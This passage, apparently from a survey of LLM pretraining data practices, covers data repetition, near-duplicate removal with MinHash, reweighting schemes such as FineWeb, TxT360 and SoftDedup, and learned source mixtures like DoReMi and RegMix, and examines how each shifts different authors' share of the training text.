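Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, found that the best number of passes was much lower than 15 to 20. In their mixtures, mathematical text did best at around five passes, and Wikipedia, code and medical text at fewer. Source size explains part of the difference between the two studies. Li and colleagues gave each source enough unique text to fill 2.5% to 10% of the training budget, and at 10%, ten passes would take up the whole run. Sedova and colleagues got their highest counts with much smaller sources. In the runs where Wikipedia and scientific papers together could fill 10% of the budget, their best count also stayed below about seven. But source size can't explain the whole difference, because Li and colleagues saw hardly any change in the best count between 2.5% and 10%.

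How model size affects the best number of passes depends on whether the text grows with the model. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) kept the scarce source at 100 million tokens and 80% of the mixture. On text derived from Wikipedia, the best count they tested fell from 48 passes for a model with 35 million parameters to 24 for one with 80 million. Chai and Xiong also found a drop with 1 billion tokens of web text, from about 15 passes at 127 million parameters to about 4 at 2 billion. When Li and colleagues increased both the source and the budget in proportion to the model, the best count rose slightly.

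A real encyclopedia stays the same size when a developer builds a bigger model with a bigger budget, and neither design quite matches that situation. The closest match is the German experiment with 50 million unique tokens. In it, the best weight was 9.5% for a model with 101 million parameters and 1.9% for one with 539 million, which trained on about five times as much text. Both weights amount to roughly 20 passes over the unique tokens. If that pattern continued, the number of passes over a fixed source could stay the same as models grew, and its authors' share of the training text would shrink in proportion as the budget grew. Models several hundred times larger might behave differently, and none of these studies tested one.

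Findings also conflict on which kinds of writing can be repeated without harm. Li and colleagues found that, of their four sources, those with a lower loss benefited from more passes. Chai and Xiong trained on one source at a time and found that heavy repetition harmed results more on predictable text, such as code, while results on books had not worsened after 16 passes.

### Harm from repeating a small part of the corpus

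The odd 2022 finding that a moderate number of repeats does the most damage has held up. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on educational web pages with models of 34 to 344 million parameters, matching the amount of training text to each model's size. As in the 2022 experiment, 10% of the training tokens came from a repeated sample.

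For the largest model, the worst case was a sample of about 4.5 million tokens that appeared about 155 times. The model's final loss matched that of a run with no repeats that used only 67% as much computing. For the smallest model, the worst case was 50,000 tokens repeated about 1,400 times. The worst cases raised the loss by only 1% to 4.2%, so "destroys" in the title is a strong word, but reducing loss by a few percent takes a lot of extra computing.

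A plausible explanation is that a large sample repeated a few times is still close to fresh text, and a tiny sample takes little capacity to memorise. A sample in between appears often enough for the model to memorise it, and is large enough to take up much of the model's capacity. Chudnovsky and colleagues found the same peak in a simple linear regression on duplicated data, which suggests that the cause isn't specific to language models.

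For the largest model, the authors in the repeated sample wrote about 0.07% of the unique text but supplied 10% of the training tokens, and the repetition made the model worse at predicting new pages. This doesn't contradict the benefits that Sedova and colleagues found. They repeated a kind of text the model would otherwise have had little of, and they measured the loss on that kind of text. Chudnovsky and colleagues repeated a random sample of ordinary pages and tested on other ordinary pages, so there was no such benefit to offset the harm from repetition.

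### When different texts act like copies

A corpus can contain repetition even if no document appears twice. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* took 1,000 web documents and made altered versions, for example by dropping words or translating the text into Chinese, French or German. It measured whether training on the original and the altered version would change a model's parameters in similar directions. In weaker models, the direction depended mostly on surface features such as language or capitalization, but the effects of a document and its translation became more similar as models became more capable.

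They also derived a formula for how much independent text a corpus effectively contains. If n documents are spread evenly over K distinct meanings, then

effective number of documents = n / (1 + ρ × (n − 1) / K)

where ρ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far a text's effect on the model depends on its meaning rather than its wording. Suppose residents write 1,000 posts about closing the main street, and the posts make 100 different points between them. For a weak model with a ρ of 0.05, the posts are worth about 670 independent ones. For a capable model with a ρ of 0.5, they are worth about 170. (Both values of ρ are invented.)

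The evidence from training is less direct. The team couldn't train models large enough to recognise shared meaning, so they used exact copies as a stand-in, drawing documents repeatedly from pools of limited size. Limiting the pool barely affected their smallest models but did more harm as the models got larger. They call exact copies a pessimistic substitute, and they didn't measure how much harm paraphrases or translations would do.

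### Rephrasing as an alternative to repetition

If another identical pass teaches a model little, a developer can have a second model rewrite the text and train on the new versions. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, started with 164,000 web documents totaling 200 million tokens. After they tuned the number of passes and other settings, a model with 300 million parameters trained on them reached a loss of 3.55. They then had Meta's Llama 3.1 8B rewrite each document up to 32 times in the form of an English Wikipedia article, and mixed the rewrites with the originals. The loss on ordinary web text fell to 3.41. They estimate that training on real text alone would have needed 1.48 times as much of it to match this loss.

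Two further methods combine each document and the text generated from it into one long document, which Kim and colleagues call a megadoc. The first joins all the rewrites of a document and puts the original at the end, which raised the figure to 1.64. The second cuts the original into pieces and inserts model-written explanations of how each piece leads to the next, which raised it to 1.80. Scores on three question-answering tests also improved.

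As with Olmo 3's synthetic text, it is hard to say whose share is growing. An average original had 1,243 tokens and an average rewrite 708, so 32 rewrites are about 18 times as long as the original page. Most of the extra share belongs to the page's author if we count by content, but to Llama 3.1 if we count by wording. The rewrites were generally less detailed than the originals, and the instruction to write an encyclopedia article would tend to remove jokes, dialect and the first person. The method that inserts explanations at least keeps the author's own sentences in their original order.

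The lower loss on real web pages shows that the rewrites kept something useful from the originals. But Kim and colleagues didn't test whether the rewrites kept an author's arguments and opinions intact, and a rewrite could preserve a page's facts while softening its judgements.

Rewritten text can also become repetitive. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* found that documents with nearly the same meaning began to accumulate in a fully synthetic corpus at about a tenth of the size at which they did in ordinary web text. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, the gains from plain rewriting levelled off at around 32 versions per document.

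## Deduplication experiments: how widely copied text loses and regains weight

In the experiments above, researchers chose which text to repeat, but the raw web also contains repeats that nobody planned, such as reprints, mirror sites, templates, and pages that a crawler collected again in later years. Deduplication reduces the weight of this text, and some developers then restore part of that weight. How much an author loses depends partly on how similar two pages must be before the software treats them as copies.

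### How MinHash finds near-duplicates

Comparing every page with every other would take far too long, since a billion pages form about 500 million billion pairs. Many developers therefore use MinHash, a method that Andrei Broder introduced in 1997. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) give the MinHash settings they used for FineWeb, their corpus of English web pages.

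The software first splits each page into overlapping sequences of five words. "The council voted to close the main street" contains four of them. The first is "the council voted to close" and the last is "to close the main street". The similarity s of two pages is the number of distinct sequences that appear on both, divided by the number that appear on at least one.

A hash function then turns each sequence into a number that looks random but is always the same for that sequence. The software applies 112 different hash functions to the page and keeps only the smallest number from each. These 112 numbers are enough to estimate similarity, however long the page is. If we pool the sequences from two pages, each sequence is equally likely to produce the smallest number. The two pages have the same minimum exactly when the sequence that produces the smallest number appears on both, which happens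 with probability s.

The 112 numbers form 14 groups of 8, and two pages match if they agree on all 8 numbers in at least one group. A given group agrees with probability s^8, so all 14 groups fail with probability (1 − s^8)^14, and

probability of a match = 1 − (1 − s^8)^14

At a similarity of 0.75, s^8 is about 0.10. All 14 groups fail with probability 0.90^14, or 23%, which leaves a 77% chance of a match. That chance rises from 5% at a similarity of 0.5 to 56% at 0.7, 92% at 0.8 and almost 99% at 0.85.

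If a newspaper reprints a 500-word agency report and changes ten scattered words, 50 of the report's 496 five-word sequences disappear and 50 new ones replace them. The similarity falls to 446/546, or 0.82, and the software has about a 95% chance of treating the reprint as a copy. With thirty scattered changes, or about one word in 17, the similarity is 0.54 and the chance is 9%. The reprint will therefore usually stay in the corpus, and the agency's reporter will keep the extra weight.

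Finally, the software links matching pages into duplicate clusters. If pages A and B both match page C, all three belong to one cluster, even if A and B don't match each other. FineWeb keeps one randomly chosen page from each cluster and deletes the rest.

### The survivor may be a copy

If deduplication keeps one page at random from a cluster of 50, the original has a 2% chance of being kept. The choice matters because near-duplicates sometimes differ in the line that gives credit. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found two versions of a news item that were identical except that one opened with the name of a town in New York State and the other with "(AP)", for the Associated Press. Which version is kept determines whether the model is ever trained on the report with the agency's name next to it.

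Some developers choose the survivor by rule. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an open model with 70 billion parameters, describes a preference for curated sources over web pages and for newer documents over older ones. The second preference can work against the original, which is often older than its copies. The makers of another open model describe a different rule for code in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). If several repositories contain the same file, they keep the copy from the one with more stars and forks, which are measures of popularity among programmers. A popular project that borrowed a file from an unknown programmer would then count as its source. (FairDeDup, the image method described earlier, shows that developers can also choose survivors to balance the groups that appear in the data.)

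A second type of deduplication removes repeated passages but keeps the rest of each document. Lee and colleagues warn that this could delete only the attribution, because the same credit line often appears in many documents. The model would then learn the content without learning its source.

### What the early experiments found

Lee and colleagues did much to make deduplication standard. They examined C4, a web corpus whose makers had already removed some duplicates, and found a 61-word sentence that appeared 61,036 times. It was vague encouragement to people choosing wedding designs. The largest cluster of near-duplicates contained 250,933 pages, although most clusters contained only two.

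The researchers trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters: one on the original C4, one after removing near-duplicate pages, and one after removing repeated passages of at least 50 tokens. Each model then generated 100,000 texts without a prompt and 100,000 more for each of four kinds of prompt. The prompts were the first 32 tokens of training or held-out documents that either had copies or did not. The table gives the percentage of generated tokens that belonged to a 50-token passage copied exactly from the training data, for models trained for one pass over the corpus.

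| Prompt | Original C4 | Near-duplicate pages removed | Repeated passages removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.93% | 0.19% | 0.14% |
| Start of a training document with copies | 35.9% | 3.3% | 5.7% |
| Start of a training document without copies | 0.42% | 0.42% | 0.22% |

Without a prompt, the models trained on deduplicated text copied from their training data about a tenth as often as the original model. After a second pass through the data, the difference was smaller, and they copied between a sixth and a ninth as often.

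The other two rows are more directly relevant to authors. The original model was about 85 times as likely to recite text when the prompt came from a copied document as when it came from an uncopied one. Some of that gap is probably because templates are easy to continue. But removing near-duplicates cut recitation of the same kind of document from 35.9% to 3.3%, so most of the effect came from the copies. Writers whose text had not been copied were recited no more often than before.

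Prediction changed in a similar way. The deduplicated models did clearly worse than the original model on held-out pages that had near-duplicates in the training data, but all the models did about equally well on pages without them. This isn't surprising, since near-duplicates made up only 3% of C4's documents, and spreading their weight over the remaining pages adds very little to each.

Lee and colleagues counted every exact match as undesirable, whether it was a phone number or a famous quotation. They also say they didn't study the harm deduplication might do.

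### FineWeb and the 2013 crawl

For the next few years, it seemed natural to assume that more deduplication was better, and Penedo and colleagues began with that assumption. After basic filtering, they had about 36 trillion tokens from 96 web crawls, the oldest from 2013. They deduplicated the crawls against one another, starting with the newest, which left 4 trillion tokens. They trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens of the text from before and after this deduplication, and averaged each model's scores on a set of benchmarks. Models trained on the deduplicated text scored barely higher than those trained on the text with duplicates, and far lower than those trained on RefinedWeb.

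To find out why, they looked at one crawl from late 2013. Deduplication had kept about 31 billion of its tokens and removed about 460 billion because the same pages also appeared elsewhere, mostly in newer crawls. They removed duplicates within the discarded text, which left 171 billion tokens, then trained one model on that and another on the text that had been kept. The model trained on the discarded text did better. When they read samples, they found the kept text had more advertisements, lists of keywords and broken formatting.

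The likely reason is that the survivors were mostly pages that no later crawl had picked up. Useful pages tend to stay online for years, while spam sites and abandoned shops tend to disappear. Global deduplication keeps one copy of each page, so it removes the extra weight that useful pages had gained by appearing in many crawls.

Penedo and colleagues next deduplicated each crawl separately. This left 20 trillion tokens, and a model trained on a sample of them matched one trained on RefinedWeb. They suggest that deduplication helps mostly by removing clusters with hundreds of thousands of pages, and that removing clusters of fewer than about 100 can do harm. They also tried four lighter ways of deduplicating across crawls, such as keeping one version per web address or deleting repeated lines, but all four made the models worse.

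### Why long-lived sites gain

If developers deduplicate each crawl separately, a page keeps one copy for every crawl that contains it. Suppose one blogger's page appears in 60 of the 96 crawls, and an equally long page by another blogger, who started in 2022, appears in 6. The first blogger then has ten times the second one's share of the training text because the first page stayed online longer and was collected more often, whether or not anyone else copied it.

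When Penedo and colleagues kept only one document per web address, the 20 trillion tokens shrank by 71.5%. Before that, each address had supplied, on average, about three and a half times as much text as the one document they kept.

Copying by other sites still adds weight, but a text can't be counted more times than there are crawls. If the crawler has a 20% chance of visiting any given site in each crawl, a page on one site would appear in about 19 of the 96 crawls. An essay on 50 sites would appear in practically all of them, because one visit to any of the 50 is enough. Its author would have five times the weight of a writer whose page is on a single site, compared with fifty times on the raw web.

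This much repetition may not suit a full-length run. The test models trained on 350 billion of the 20 trillion tokens, so a page with 96 copies appeared in training fewer than two times on average. A run over the whole corpus would process it 96 times, far more than the repetition experiments support. Penedo and colleagues use a simulation with 100 identical crawls to show how small experiments can make duplicates look harmless. In a sample of 1 billion tokens almost every document is unique, but in a sample of 1 trillion most documents appear several times, up to about eight.

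Whether developers look for copies within each source or across all of them also affects authors who appear in several sources. According to *SlimPajama-DC* (2023), most developers deduplicate each source separately because it is simpler and takes less computation. A court opinion that appears in a legal database and on a law firm's website then keeps two copies, and the judge's combined share of the training text depends on the mixture weights of both sources.

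### Ways of restoring weight

An alternative to leaving duplicates in place is rehydration, which repeats each document that survives deduplication according to how many copies it had. The makers of TxT360, the corpus behind the model in *K2-V2*, did this with 99 crawls and a set of curated sources. They repeat a web document 3 times if it had 2 to 5 copies, 5 times if it had up to 100, 8 times if it had up to 1,000, and 10 times if it had more. Outside the web crawls, they give any document with a copy a weight of 2. They chose these values by judgement after small experiments.

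Weight under this schedule is sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than the number of copies. A square root or a logarithm would do the same job without steps. The square root is the formula for temperature sampling with τ = 2, applied to copies instead of volume. The TxT360 schedule is very close to a logarithm, 1 + ln c, where c is the number of copies. Here is the weight of a text under each rule, where 1 is the weight of a text that nobody copied:

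| Rule | 1 copy | 3 copies | 50 copies | 500 copies | 5,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deduplication | 1 | 3 | 50 | 500 | 5,000 |
| One document per cluster | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One document per cluster and crawl (FineWeb) | 1 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 50 | 1 to 96 | 1 to 96 |
| Square root | 1 | 1.7 | 7.1 | 22 | 71 |
| 1 + ln c | 1 | 2.1 | 4.9 | 7.2 | 9.5 |
| TxT360 schedule | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
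| FineWeb2 schedule | 1 | 1 to 10 | 1 to 10 | 1 to 10 | probably 1 |

Under the TxT360 schedule, the essayist whose work appears on 50 websites gets a weight of 5, a tenth of the original weight but five times that of a writer without copies. A text with two copies gets 3, more than the 2 it would have had without deduplication. Somebody who posts the same advertisement on 5,000 sites gets 10, and the last 4,000 or so postings add no weight.

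The last row can't have exact numbers because the weights differ between languages. *FineWeb2* objects to the TxT360 schedule because small corpora have smaller clusters, so fixed steps don't transfer from English to Telugu. It also objects that the schedule gives the highest weight to the most copied documents, which it found to be generally poor.

They set their own weights using their quality filters. For each cluster size, they measured what percentage of documents the filters removed. The size with the lowest removal rate got a weight of 10, every size with a rate above the overall average got 1, and the others got values in between. In French, removal rates were above average for both documents without copies and those with the most copies. The same pattern appeared in most of the languages they checked, so moderately copied text gains the most weight. Its author can end up with ten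 times the share of someone whose equally long page nobody copied.

The team had also trained separate models on documents from different ranges of cluster size, and the results agreed closely with the removal rates. This matters because the filters that clean the corpus also determine the weights, so the argument might otherwise be circular. In models with about 1.5 billion parameters, rehydration generally raised benchmark scores, even in languages where deduplication had little effect.

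### How much repetition K2-V2's web text contained

*K2-V2* lists the proportion of the training mix that came from documents with each number of copies, which shows how the schedule affected the web text as a whole. The table combines the web pages that scored highest on a quality filter with the rest. The last column is an estimate with the effect of the repeats removed.

| Copies found | Repeats | Share of web text in training | Approximate share of unique web text |
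|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 35% | 70% |
| 2 to 5 | 3 | 33% | 20% |
| 6 to 100 | 5 | 32% | 10% |
| 101 to 1,000 | 8 | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| More than 1,000 | 10 | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Writers whose pages had no copies supplied roughly 70% of the unique text but only 35% of the training text, so the schedule halved their share of the web text compared with hard deduplication. Almost all of the weight they lost went to pages with 2 to 100 copies. The disagreement about the most copied documents matters little, because pages with more than 100 copies made up under 1% of the web text in training even with the highest weights.

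The same figures support the idea that copied pages are better, at least by a classifier's standard. Copied pages made up about half of the unique text among the pages the quality filter selected and about a quarter among the rest. However, the filter gives higher scores to pages with features such as headings, lists and tables, so the difference may only reflect that the people who maintain and copy web pages prefer the same features.

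"Copies" in these counts include later versions of the same page. The K2-V2 developers found that their smaller clusters typically came from a single document edited by its owner over the years, such as a staff list. They call the number of years a document persists a simple but effective signal of quality. Their schedule therefore also rewards long-lived sites, but far less than FineWeb's method does. The blogger whose page is in 60 crawls and the one whose page is in 6 would each get 5 repeats, if neither page had other copies.

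The counts may also miss some copying. The developers first removed about 17% of documents as exact duplicates, and they describe keeping cluster statistics only for the near-duplicate stage that followed. An essay that other sites reprinted word for word could therefore have a lower count than one they altered slightly.

### Reweighting by wording

In *SoftDedup*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2024) keep every document in the corpus but sample those with common text less often. They measure commonness with a simple statistical model rather than by counting copies. The model estimates how likely each word is after the three before it, and a document's commonness is the average probability of its words. They then sort the documents by commonness, divide them into 20 equal groups, and sample the most common group about a tenth as often as the least common.

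Copying a document raises its commonness because the statistical model counts the same phrases many times. Clichés and stock phrases also raise it, so an original product description in conventional language may lose weight even though nobody copied it. The method reduces the weight of heavily copied text only modestly. If weights differ tenfold between the rarest and most common groups, 50 copies of an essay still have at least five times the total weight of a single page in the rarest group, and 5,000 copies of an advertisement have at least 500 times. The table of copy weights therefore omits this method.

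In tests with models of 1.3 billion parameters and 40 billion training tokens, average accuracy on 12 tasks was 36.8% with the original web text, 37.4% after ordinary deduplication and 38.6% with SoftDedup. However, ordinary deduplication did better than SoftDedup on two tests of factual knowledge. SoftDedup also helped on corpora that other teams had already deduplicated, where models reached the same perplexity with at least 26% fewer training steps.

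Rare wording can come from a poet, a dialect writer or a broken program. He and colleagues used corpora whose makers had already filtered out much of the gibberish, and they didn't examine whose writing gained weight. Going by the formula, writers of African American Language would probably gain weight from this step if earlier filters had left their documents in. Perplexity filters like the one in the AboutMe audit instead favour documents that a statistical model predicts well, so a pipeline that used both would partly undo its own reweighting.

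### Hard deduplication in 2026

Restoring weight has not become standard practice. The company Reflection published its report on Beam, a model for coding and reasoning, in November 2026. Beam's developers started with 245 billion web pages and removed exact duplicates, which left 97 billion documents. They then removed near-duplicates from the English and technical text, using MinHash to find candidates and a slower comparison of the wording to confirm them. This cut another 52.6% of the tokens, with losses ranging from 36% for mathematical pages to 53% for general English ones.

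When two documents match, the software removes the one ranked lower, based on source and quality. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says the developers accept some false matches in exchange for speed. In some highly repetitive clusters, the software skips the step that confirms a match, so it could delete a page that resembles a template but has original content.

After deduplication, the developers repeat some text, using quality-aware upsampling like Olmo 3's. They drop the lower-scoring English web pages and repeat the best ones about twice, regardless of how many sites had carried each page.

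### What people and programs copy

The most heavily copied text on the web comes mostly from machines and businesses. In C4, one notice from wallpaper sites appeared 40,340 times, a repair firm's instructions for sending in equipment 5,900 times, and an estate agent's sales text 5,358 times, while a blurb about a well-known self-help author appeared five times. On some sites, every page was a near-duplicate of another, and the worst of these sites had 4,883 pages. Lee and colleagues also mention licences as text repeated for legal reasons, but give no count. In TxT360, clusters of 1,000 or more documents usually contained disclaimers or terms and conditions.

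News has more duplication than the web in general. Near-duplicates made up 13.6% of RealNews, a collection of news articles, against 3.0% of C4 and 0.4% of English Wikipedia. Lee and colleagues found that many of them were the same article on several sites, and that news aggregators were especially common among the sites with the most duplication. One review site had 73,403 pages in the collection, 92% of them near-duplicates. These figures don't separate agency reports from press releases or stolen articles, so nobody can use them to work out how much weight news agencies lose.

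We can use the proportions in *K2-V2* to roughly estimate how much of the text from curated sources had a copy elsewhere in the corpus, after adjusting for that text's double weight.

| Source | Text with at least one copy |
|---|---|
| Public-domain books | 41% |
| US court opinions | 22% |
| Academic papers | 7% |
| Stack Exchange | 1% |
| Wikipedia | 0.3% |

Wikipedia's low figure is surprising, since its licence lets anyone republish its articles. Sites that reuse an article may add so much of their own text, or copy so little of the article, that the page falls below the threshold for a match. If so, deduplication doesn't remove these copies, and Wikipedia's editors keep the extra weight the copies give them.

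The two sources at the top contain text that anyone may reprint. If their text is copied partly because reprinting is allowed, then a schedule that gives more weight to copied text also gives more weight to writers who can't or don't stop the copying. A living novelist whose publisher has pirated editions taken down would have fewer copies, and so less weight, than an equally popular novelist who died in 1900. This is an inference from the kind of source, and the figures can't confirm it because they don't show who made the copies or why.

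The findings about long-lived pages also don't show who was behind them, because none of these teams recorded who owned the pages in their clusters. Rewarding persistence plausibly favours institutions, since universities, governments and newspapers can pay to keep a site online for decades, while a student's blog may vanish after graduation. But small clusters could also include plenty of pages that hobbyists have maintained since the 1990s.

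Scripture is a special case because its copies are often translations. In 70% of FineWeb2's 1,868 combinations of language and script, more than half of the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. The software compares documents only within a language, and MinHash wouldn't match a translation to its original anyway. A Bible passage can therefore survive deduplication once in every language that has it. If a language has little other text online, Bible translators may have written much of what a model learns from in that language.

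## Learned mixtures: which sources the optimisation methods favour

People chose the weights in the GPT-3 and Pile recipes by judgement. With newer methods, developers pick a goal, such as low loss or high test scores, and software uses small models to find a mixture that comes close to it.

### How DoReMi works

In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) looked for weights that would suit every domain in a corpus, without using any benchmark. They trained two small models before the large one.

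One model, the reference model, is trained normally on a starting mixture. Its loss on a passage is a rough measure of how predictable the passage is to a trained model of that size.

The other is the proxy model, which has the same size but trains while the software keeps changing the weights. All domains start equal, so each of The Pile's 22 sources starts at 4.5%. At every step, the software takes a batch of passages and calculates

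excess loss of domain k = average over its tokens of max(proxy's loss − reference model's loss, 0)

new weight of domain k ∝ old weight × exp(excess loss)

It rescales the weights to add up to one and blends in 0.1% of an equal mixture so that no domain's weight reaches zero. The proxy then learns from the batch, with each domain's loss multiplied by its new weight.

Suppose the excess loss is 0.3 on court opinions and 0.1 on novels. One update raises the weight of court opinions relative to novels by a factor of e^0.2, or 1.22, and ten such updates would raise it by a factor of 7.4. In practice, the extra weight reduces the proxy model's excess loss on court opinions, so their weight stops climbing.

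Xie and colleagues then average the domain weights over all the steps and discard both small models. They train the large model normally, drawing passages from each domain in proportion to its average weight.

The method needs the comparison with the reference model because, without it, the hardest text would get the most weight, even if no amount of training could make that text predictable. When Xie and colleagues left the comparison out, the resulting model predicted all 22 domains worse than a model trained on the starting mixture.

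With the comparison in place, they used two models with 280 million parameters to set the weights for one with 8 billion, which trained on about 105 billion tokens of The Pile. Its average accuracy on five tests, mostly of question answering, was 26.6%, against 20.0% for the same model trained with the starting weights. It matched the final accuracy of the model with the starting weights after 75,000 of the 200,000 training steps. Training the two small models took 8% as much computing as training the large one.

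### Who gained and lost on The Pile

Xie and colleagues also ran the method with reference and proxy models of 1 billion parameters. The table shows both sets of weights for some of the sources.

| Source | Starting weight | Weight with 280-million proxy | Weight with 1-billion proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 11.2% | 60.6% | 12.0% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 12.5% | 10.2% | 32.9% |
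| Biomedical abstracts (PubMed) | 8.5% | 1.1% | 14.6% |
| Biomedical articles (PubMed Central) | 10.7% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Research preprints (arXiv) | 10.5% | 0.4% | 3.8% |
| Stack Exchange | 9.3% | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| English Wikipedia | 9.2% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Books3 | 6.8% | 2.2% | 7.4% |
| US court opinions | 3.9% | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| YouTube subtitles | 0.4% | 5.0% | 1.6% |
| Philosophy papers (PhilPapers) | 0.3% | 2.7% | 0.6% |

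(The starting weights differ from those in The Pile's own table, which gives Wikipedia 1.5% and Books3 12.1%. The likely reason is that Xie and colleagues counted passages of up to 1,024 tokens instead of bytes. A short encyclopedia article counts as one passage, and so does a full-length piece of a novel.)

In the Pile, preprints got two passes for every pass over Common Crawl pages. A passage from a preprint counted about 1/80 as much as a passage from a web page under the smaller proxy model's weights, and about two thirds as much under the larger proxy's. A passage from Books3 counted 1.5 times as much as a web passage under the Pile's original weights, 0.09 times as much under the smaller proxy's, and 1.5 times as much under the larger proxy's. Eight of the 22 sources gained weight with one proxy and lost it with the other.

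So a novelist's share could rise or fall depending on the size of the models in a preliminary experiment. The length of that experiment also affects the weights. Some domains had very high weights early in the proxy's training and lost most of that weight within 50,000 steps. Because the final weights are averages over the run, a shorter run would give those domains higher final weights.

The 8-billion model predicted all 22 domains better with either proxy's weights than with the starting ones, so a developer who only wants to beat the starting mixture can give biomedical abstracts 1% of the weight or 15%. The smaller proxy may have found better weights, since its weights led to an accuracy of 26.6%, compared with 22.4% for the larger proxy's. Xie and colleagues suspect that their algorithm trains larger proxies badly, and the 1-billion proxy did predict every domain worse than an ordinary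 model of its size.

### Is a worst-case goal fair to authors?

DoReMi is designed to minimise the largest excess loss of any domain. Xie and colleagues suggest that this can make models fairer, because training on average loss may neglect groups that contribute little text, whereas minimising the worst-case loss takes every group into account. Some small sources did gain weight with the smaller proxy, including philosophy papers, which rose tenfold, and YouTube subtitles, which rose twelvefold.

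However, these groups are domains that developers define. Common Crawl's web pages, written by millions of people, are a single domain. If the proxy predicted pages in African American Language poorly, the average over all web pages would barely change, and those writers would gain nothing. They could benefit only if somebody made their text a separate domain.

The comparison with the reference model can also keep a group's weight low if the starting mixture has little text from that group. The reference model will predict the group badly, so the proxy's excess loss on it will be small. On a second corpus, GLaM, the weights depended heavily on the starting mixture. Xie and colleagues started from equal weights, then trained a new reference model on the resulting mixture and ran the method again. In the second round, conversations rose from 10% to 22%, while forums fell from 16% to 4% and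 news from 10% to 2%. A third round changed almost nothing.

It may seem impossible for a domain to lose weight without the model getting worse at predicting it. Xie and colleagues show how this can happen with an invented language of three words and three domains. The model starts by guessing that each word is equally likely. After n examples from a domain, its expected squared error is

error = (n × H + D) / (n + 1)²

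H measures how varied the domain's words are, and D measures how far the starting guess is from the truth. The table shows the formula applied to 500 examples, with errors in millionths.

| Frequencies of the three words | Error with equal weights | DoReMi's weight | Error with DoReMi's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 24 | 0.39 | 17 |
| 70%, 20%, 10% | 2,730 | 0.61 | 1,500 |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 3,950 | 0 | 0 |

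The completely random domain loses all its weight and still has no error, because the starting guess was already right and samples could only add noise. The perfectly predictable domain ends with slightly more than a third of the weight, but most of the freed weight goes to the partly predictable domain.

Xie and colleagues think something similar happened in The Pile, where the most and least predictable sources could lose weight with little harm to the model. The share of a set of mathematics exercises fell from 2.0% to 0.2%, which fits this explanation because exercises written to a pattern are easy to learn. The comparison is less convincing for unusual human writing. A poem may be very hard to predict, but it doesn't resemble words drawn at random, so a model wouldn't predict it well without training on poems.

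The results strongly suggest that giving an author's text less weight needn't make a model worse at predicting it. The weight on preprints fell by 97%, yet the 8-billion-parameter model's loss on them also fell, from 1.64 to 1.38. But when the proxy and the main model both had between 510 million and 1 billion parameters, 3 to 7 of the 22 domains failed to improve.

The loss on a domain can also fall while its authors lose influence over the model's answers. A held-out preprint is usually easy to recognise, so its loss mostly measures how well the model continues scientific writing. Under the idealised formula from the theory section, the change in weights would divide the odds that a preprint author is speaking, rather than a Common Crawl author, by about 160. The model could become better at continuing physics papers but much less likely to answer an ambiguous question as a physicist would.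 Xie and colleagues didn't test for this.

### Reusing the weights elsewhere

Copying DoReMi's published weights would save other developers the preliminary runs, but it can make a model slightly worse. *Efficient Online Data Mixing For Language Model Pre-Training* (Albalak, Pan and colleagues, 2023) tested the weights on models with 1 billion parameters, using 50 billion tokens from The Pile. Average perplexity was 0.7% worse than with The Pile's own weights.

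The tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, may have caused the problem. Theirs had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and DoReMi's had 256,000. After a discussion with the DoReMi team, they obtained weights recalculated for their own tokenizer, and these improved perplexity by 2.6%. Nobody has explained why the vocabulary should matter so much. The two teams may also have used different baselines, since the starting weights in *DoReMi* differ from those in The Pile's table.

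Albalak and colleagues proposed a method that adjusts the weights during the main run, without a proxy. It draws more often from sources with higher current loss but keeps some weight on every source. The resulting weights were more nearly equal than The Pile's. Philosophy papers, posts from the technology forum Hacker News, and a collection of self-published books gained the most weight, while code, preprints and biomedical articles lost the most.

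This method reached a perplexity 2.4% lower than the recalculated DoReMi weights. Of the four mixtures compared, its mixture gave the best predictions in nine domains and the worst in four, including Books3 and both sources of web pages. Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU was 28.4%, compared with 27.5% for The Pile's weights. Guessing would give 25%, so this is weak evidence of greater knowledge.

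### Predicting the best mixture from many small runs

Another approach is to train many tiny models on different mixtures and use the results to predict how other mixtures will perform. *REGMIX* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) trained 512 models with 1 million parameters, each on 1 billion tokens from a random mixture. It then fitted a statistical model that predicts the loss from the mixture weights, used it to score a large number of untried mixtures, and averaged the best 100.

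The researchers chose to minimise the loss on Common Crawl pages because, among 64 larger models, it tracked benchmark scores more closely than the loss on Wikipedia did. They used only the 17 Pile sources still available without copyright problems, which left out Books3. The table compares their weights with earlier ones, rescaled to the same 17 sources.

| Source | The Pile | DoReMi, 280-million proxy | Online mixing | RegMix |
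|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 14.2% | 74.3% | 8.9% | 87.0% |
| English Wikipedia | 11.7% | 8.6% | 5.0% | 1.6% |
| Research preprints | 13.4% | 0.4% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| Biomedical articles | 13.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 0.3% |
| Stack Exchange | 11.8% | 1.9% | 3.5% | 0% |
| Older books (Project Gutenberg) | 2.5% | 0.9% | 6.7% | 0.2% |
| Chat logs of Ubuntu users | 0.9% | 1.1% | 3.6% | 6.4% |
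| **Average test score, 1-billion model** | **45.1** | **46.8** | **45.0** | **47.3** |

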